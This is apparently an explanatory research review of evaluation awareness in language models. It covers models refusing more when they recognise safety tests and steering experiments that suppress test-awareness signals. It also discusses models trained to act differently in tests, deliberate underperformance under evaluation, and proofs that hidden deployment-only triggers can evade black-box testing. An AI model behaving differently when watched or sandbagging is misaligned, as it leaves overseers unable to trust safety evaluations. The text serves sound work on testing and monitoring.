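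Models often behave more cautiously when they mention a test, but how much more depends on the kind of test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because the model often treated them as tests. It refused 35% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 43% when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its abilities, and 80% when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its safety. These figures don't prove that recognizing a test caused the refusals, since an especially alarming request could prompt both.

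Zhuang and Aranguri checked for a causal effect by inserting a short sentence about a test into reasoning that had not mentioned one. In their main comparison, compliance rates differed by 22 points between a sentence about following instructions and one about the ability to refuse. This is good evidence that the content of the reasoning affects compliance, but the paper is inconsistent about which sentence raised it, so the size of the gap is more trustworthy than its direction.

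Another approach is to change a model's internal activity directly, which researchers call steering. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card in which suppressing one internal signal of being tested led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". Suppressing other such signals, or random ones, had much less effect. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

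Steering a model to suppress signs of test awareness can mislead, because the suppressed signal may also affect other behavior. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found neurons in the model QwQ-32B that were unusually active or inactive when its reasoning mentioned a test. Holding these neurons at their usual level nearly eliminated such mentions and made the model refuse harmful requests less often. But refusals also fell, from 57% to 46%, on questions where the model hadn't originally mentioned a test. Doing the same to random neurons lowered refusals only to 55%.

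The researchers then repeated the experiment while preserving the neurons' direct contribution to refusal. About half of the lost refusals returned, which suggests that this share of the drop came from interfering directly with refusal. The missing statements about tests explained only 4–10% of the drop, and even that could be chance. Recognition that the model didn't express could account for at most 39–47%. A researcher who saw only the overall drop might have attributed all of it to recognition.

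Other results are mixed. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, a 2026 comparison of three risky behaviors, found that telling models about an evaluation made two of the behaviors less common but slightly increased the third, deliberate underperformance, which can make a model look less dangerous than it is. Hints that someone would check the answers had no consistent effect. Donnelly and colleagues cite one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had little effect on open models' answers.

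A model can also behave differently in tests without mentioning them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a program expects) more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers removed every detectable mention of testing from one model's reasoning, it still added type hints more often in tests, by 7 percentage points. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points. The experiment shows that a model's silence about testing is weak evidence that it will behave the same way in real use. It doesn't show that ordinary models have such habits, because both models were deliberately trained to have this one.

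Recognizing a test clearly changes some models' behavior in some tests, but the size and direction of the effect vary too much for a standard correction. So a tester who finds that a model recognizes a test still has to measure whether r₁ and r₀ differ for the behavior being tested.

### What outputs alone cannot exclude

A mathematical result describes the worst case. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain trigger inputs. The proof makes these assumptions:

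- Triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share δ of deployment inputs.
- On triggers, the unsafe model's average harm differs from its average elsewhere by L, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The tester sees only outputs, for m inputs drawn independently from the test distribution, and has no deployment data.

The probability that the test contains no triggers is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. When that happens, the two models' outputs look the same, so the tester has no basis for telling them apart. But their risks in deployment differ by at least δ × L, so any single estimate must be badly wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, the expected error for one of the two models is at least

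(δ × L ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose one model never causes a certain harm, and another causes it whenever an input contains a trigger, but never otherwise. If triggers appear in one in 10,000 test inputs and 10% of deployment inputs, the models' true failure rates in deployment are 0% and 10%. Estimating these rates from 1,000 test inputs gives an expected error of at least 2.3 percentage points for at least one of the models.

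The bound depends heavily on how much the test and deployment distributions differ. If the tester could sample real conversations, triggers would make up 10% of the test inputs too, and a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include some. Replaying recent conversations therefore avoids much of the problem, unless the replay can't reproduce the trigger.

The bound is much smaller, (ε × L ÷ 4) × (1 − m × ε), when testers choose each input based on earlier results. In this part of the proof, the triggers are scattered at random, so no strategy finds them more easily than guessing. But random triggers are also expected to be as rare in deployment as in testing, so the unsafe model does less harm. In the example above, the bound falls to about 0.002 percentage points. Srivastava gets a large gap again by assuming that triggers depend on a secret that is available in deployment but not to the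 tester. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical amount of testing would then reveal the difference.

These models are deliberately constructed, and Srivastava says the bounds do not imply that typical trained models work this way. The result shows that a clean set of outputs can't rule out hidden triggers, but it isn't evidence that any current model has them.

### Evidence from inside the model

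In principle, a probe could detect the internal state that leads to harmful behavior before any harm occurs. Srivastava shows how to estimate how often that state occurs in deployment, even with an imperfect probe:

estimated share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a probe catches 80% of true cases, wrongly flags 5% of other conversations and flags 12.5% of all conversations, the estimated share of true cases is (12.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 10%. Even with a probe, this calculation needs a representative sample of deployment conversations. It works poorly for very rare states, because a tiny error in the false-alarm rate would be larger than the share of true cases.

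It is harder to measure the probe's accuracy, because nobody can directly observe whether a model has silently recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues addressed this by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to print a § sign in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three kinds of method for predicting the sign from the model's earlier internal activity. On four benchmarks, the best version of each kind had a median AUROC of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63, respectively. None worked reliably on every benchmark.

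The § sign was an imperfect label because it appeared on nearly every question in MMLU, which looks like an exam, but on only 5% of HarmBench's harmful requests. The model mostly responded to exam-like formatting, so the experiment is weaker evidence of whether these methods could detect a model that recognizes a safety test. Exam formatting is also an obvious cue, and subtler forms of recognition could be harder to detect.

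For now, internal methods may be more useful for deciding what to test next than for certifying a model as safe. If suppressing a model's internal signal that it is being tested increases misbehavior, and suppressing random signals doesn't, testers have good reason to repeat the test with more realistic prompts. If nothing changes, the model may behave the same way in real use, or the testers may have suppressed the wrong signal.
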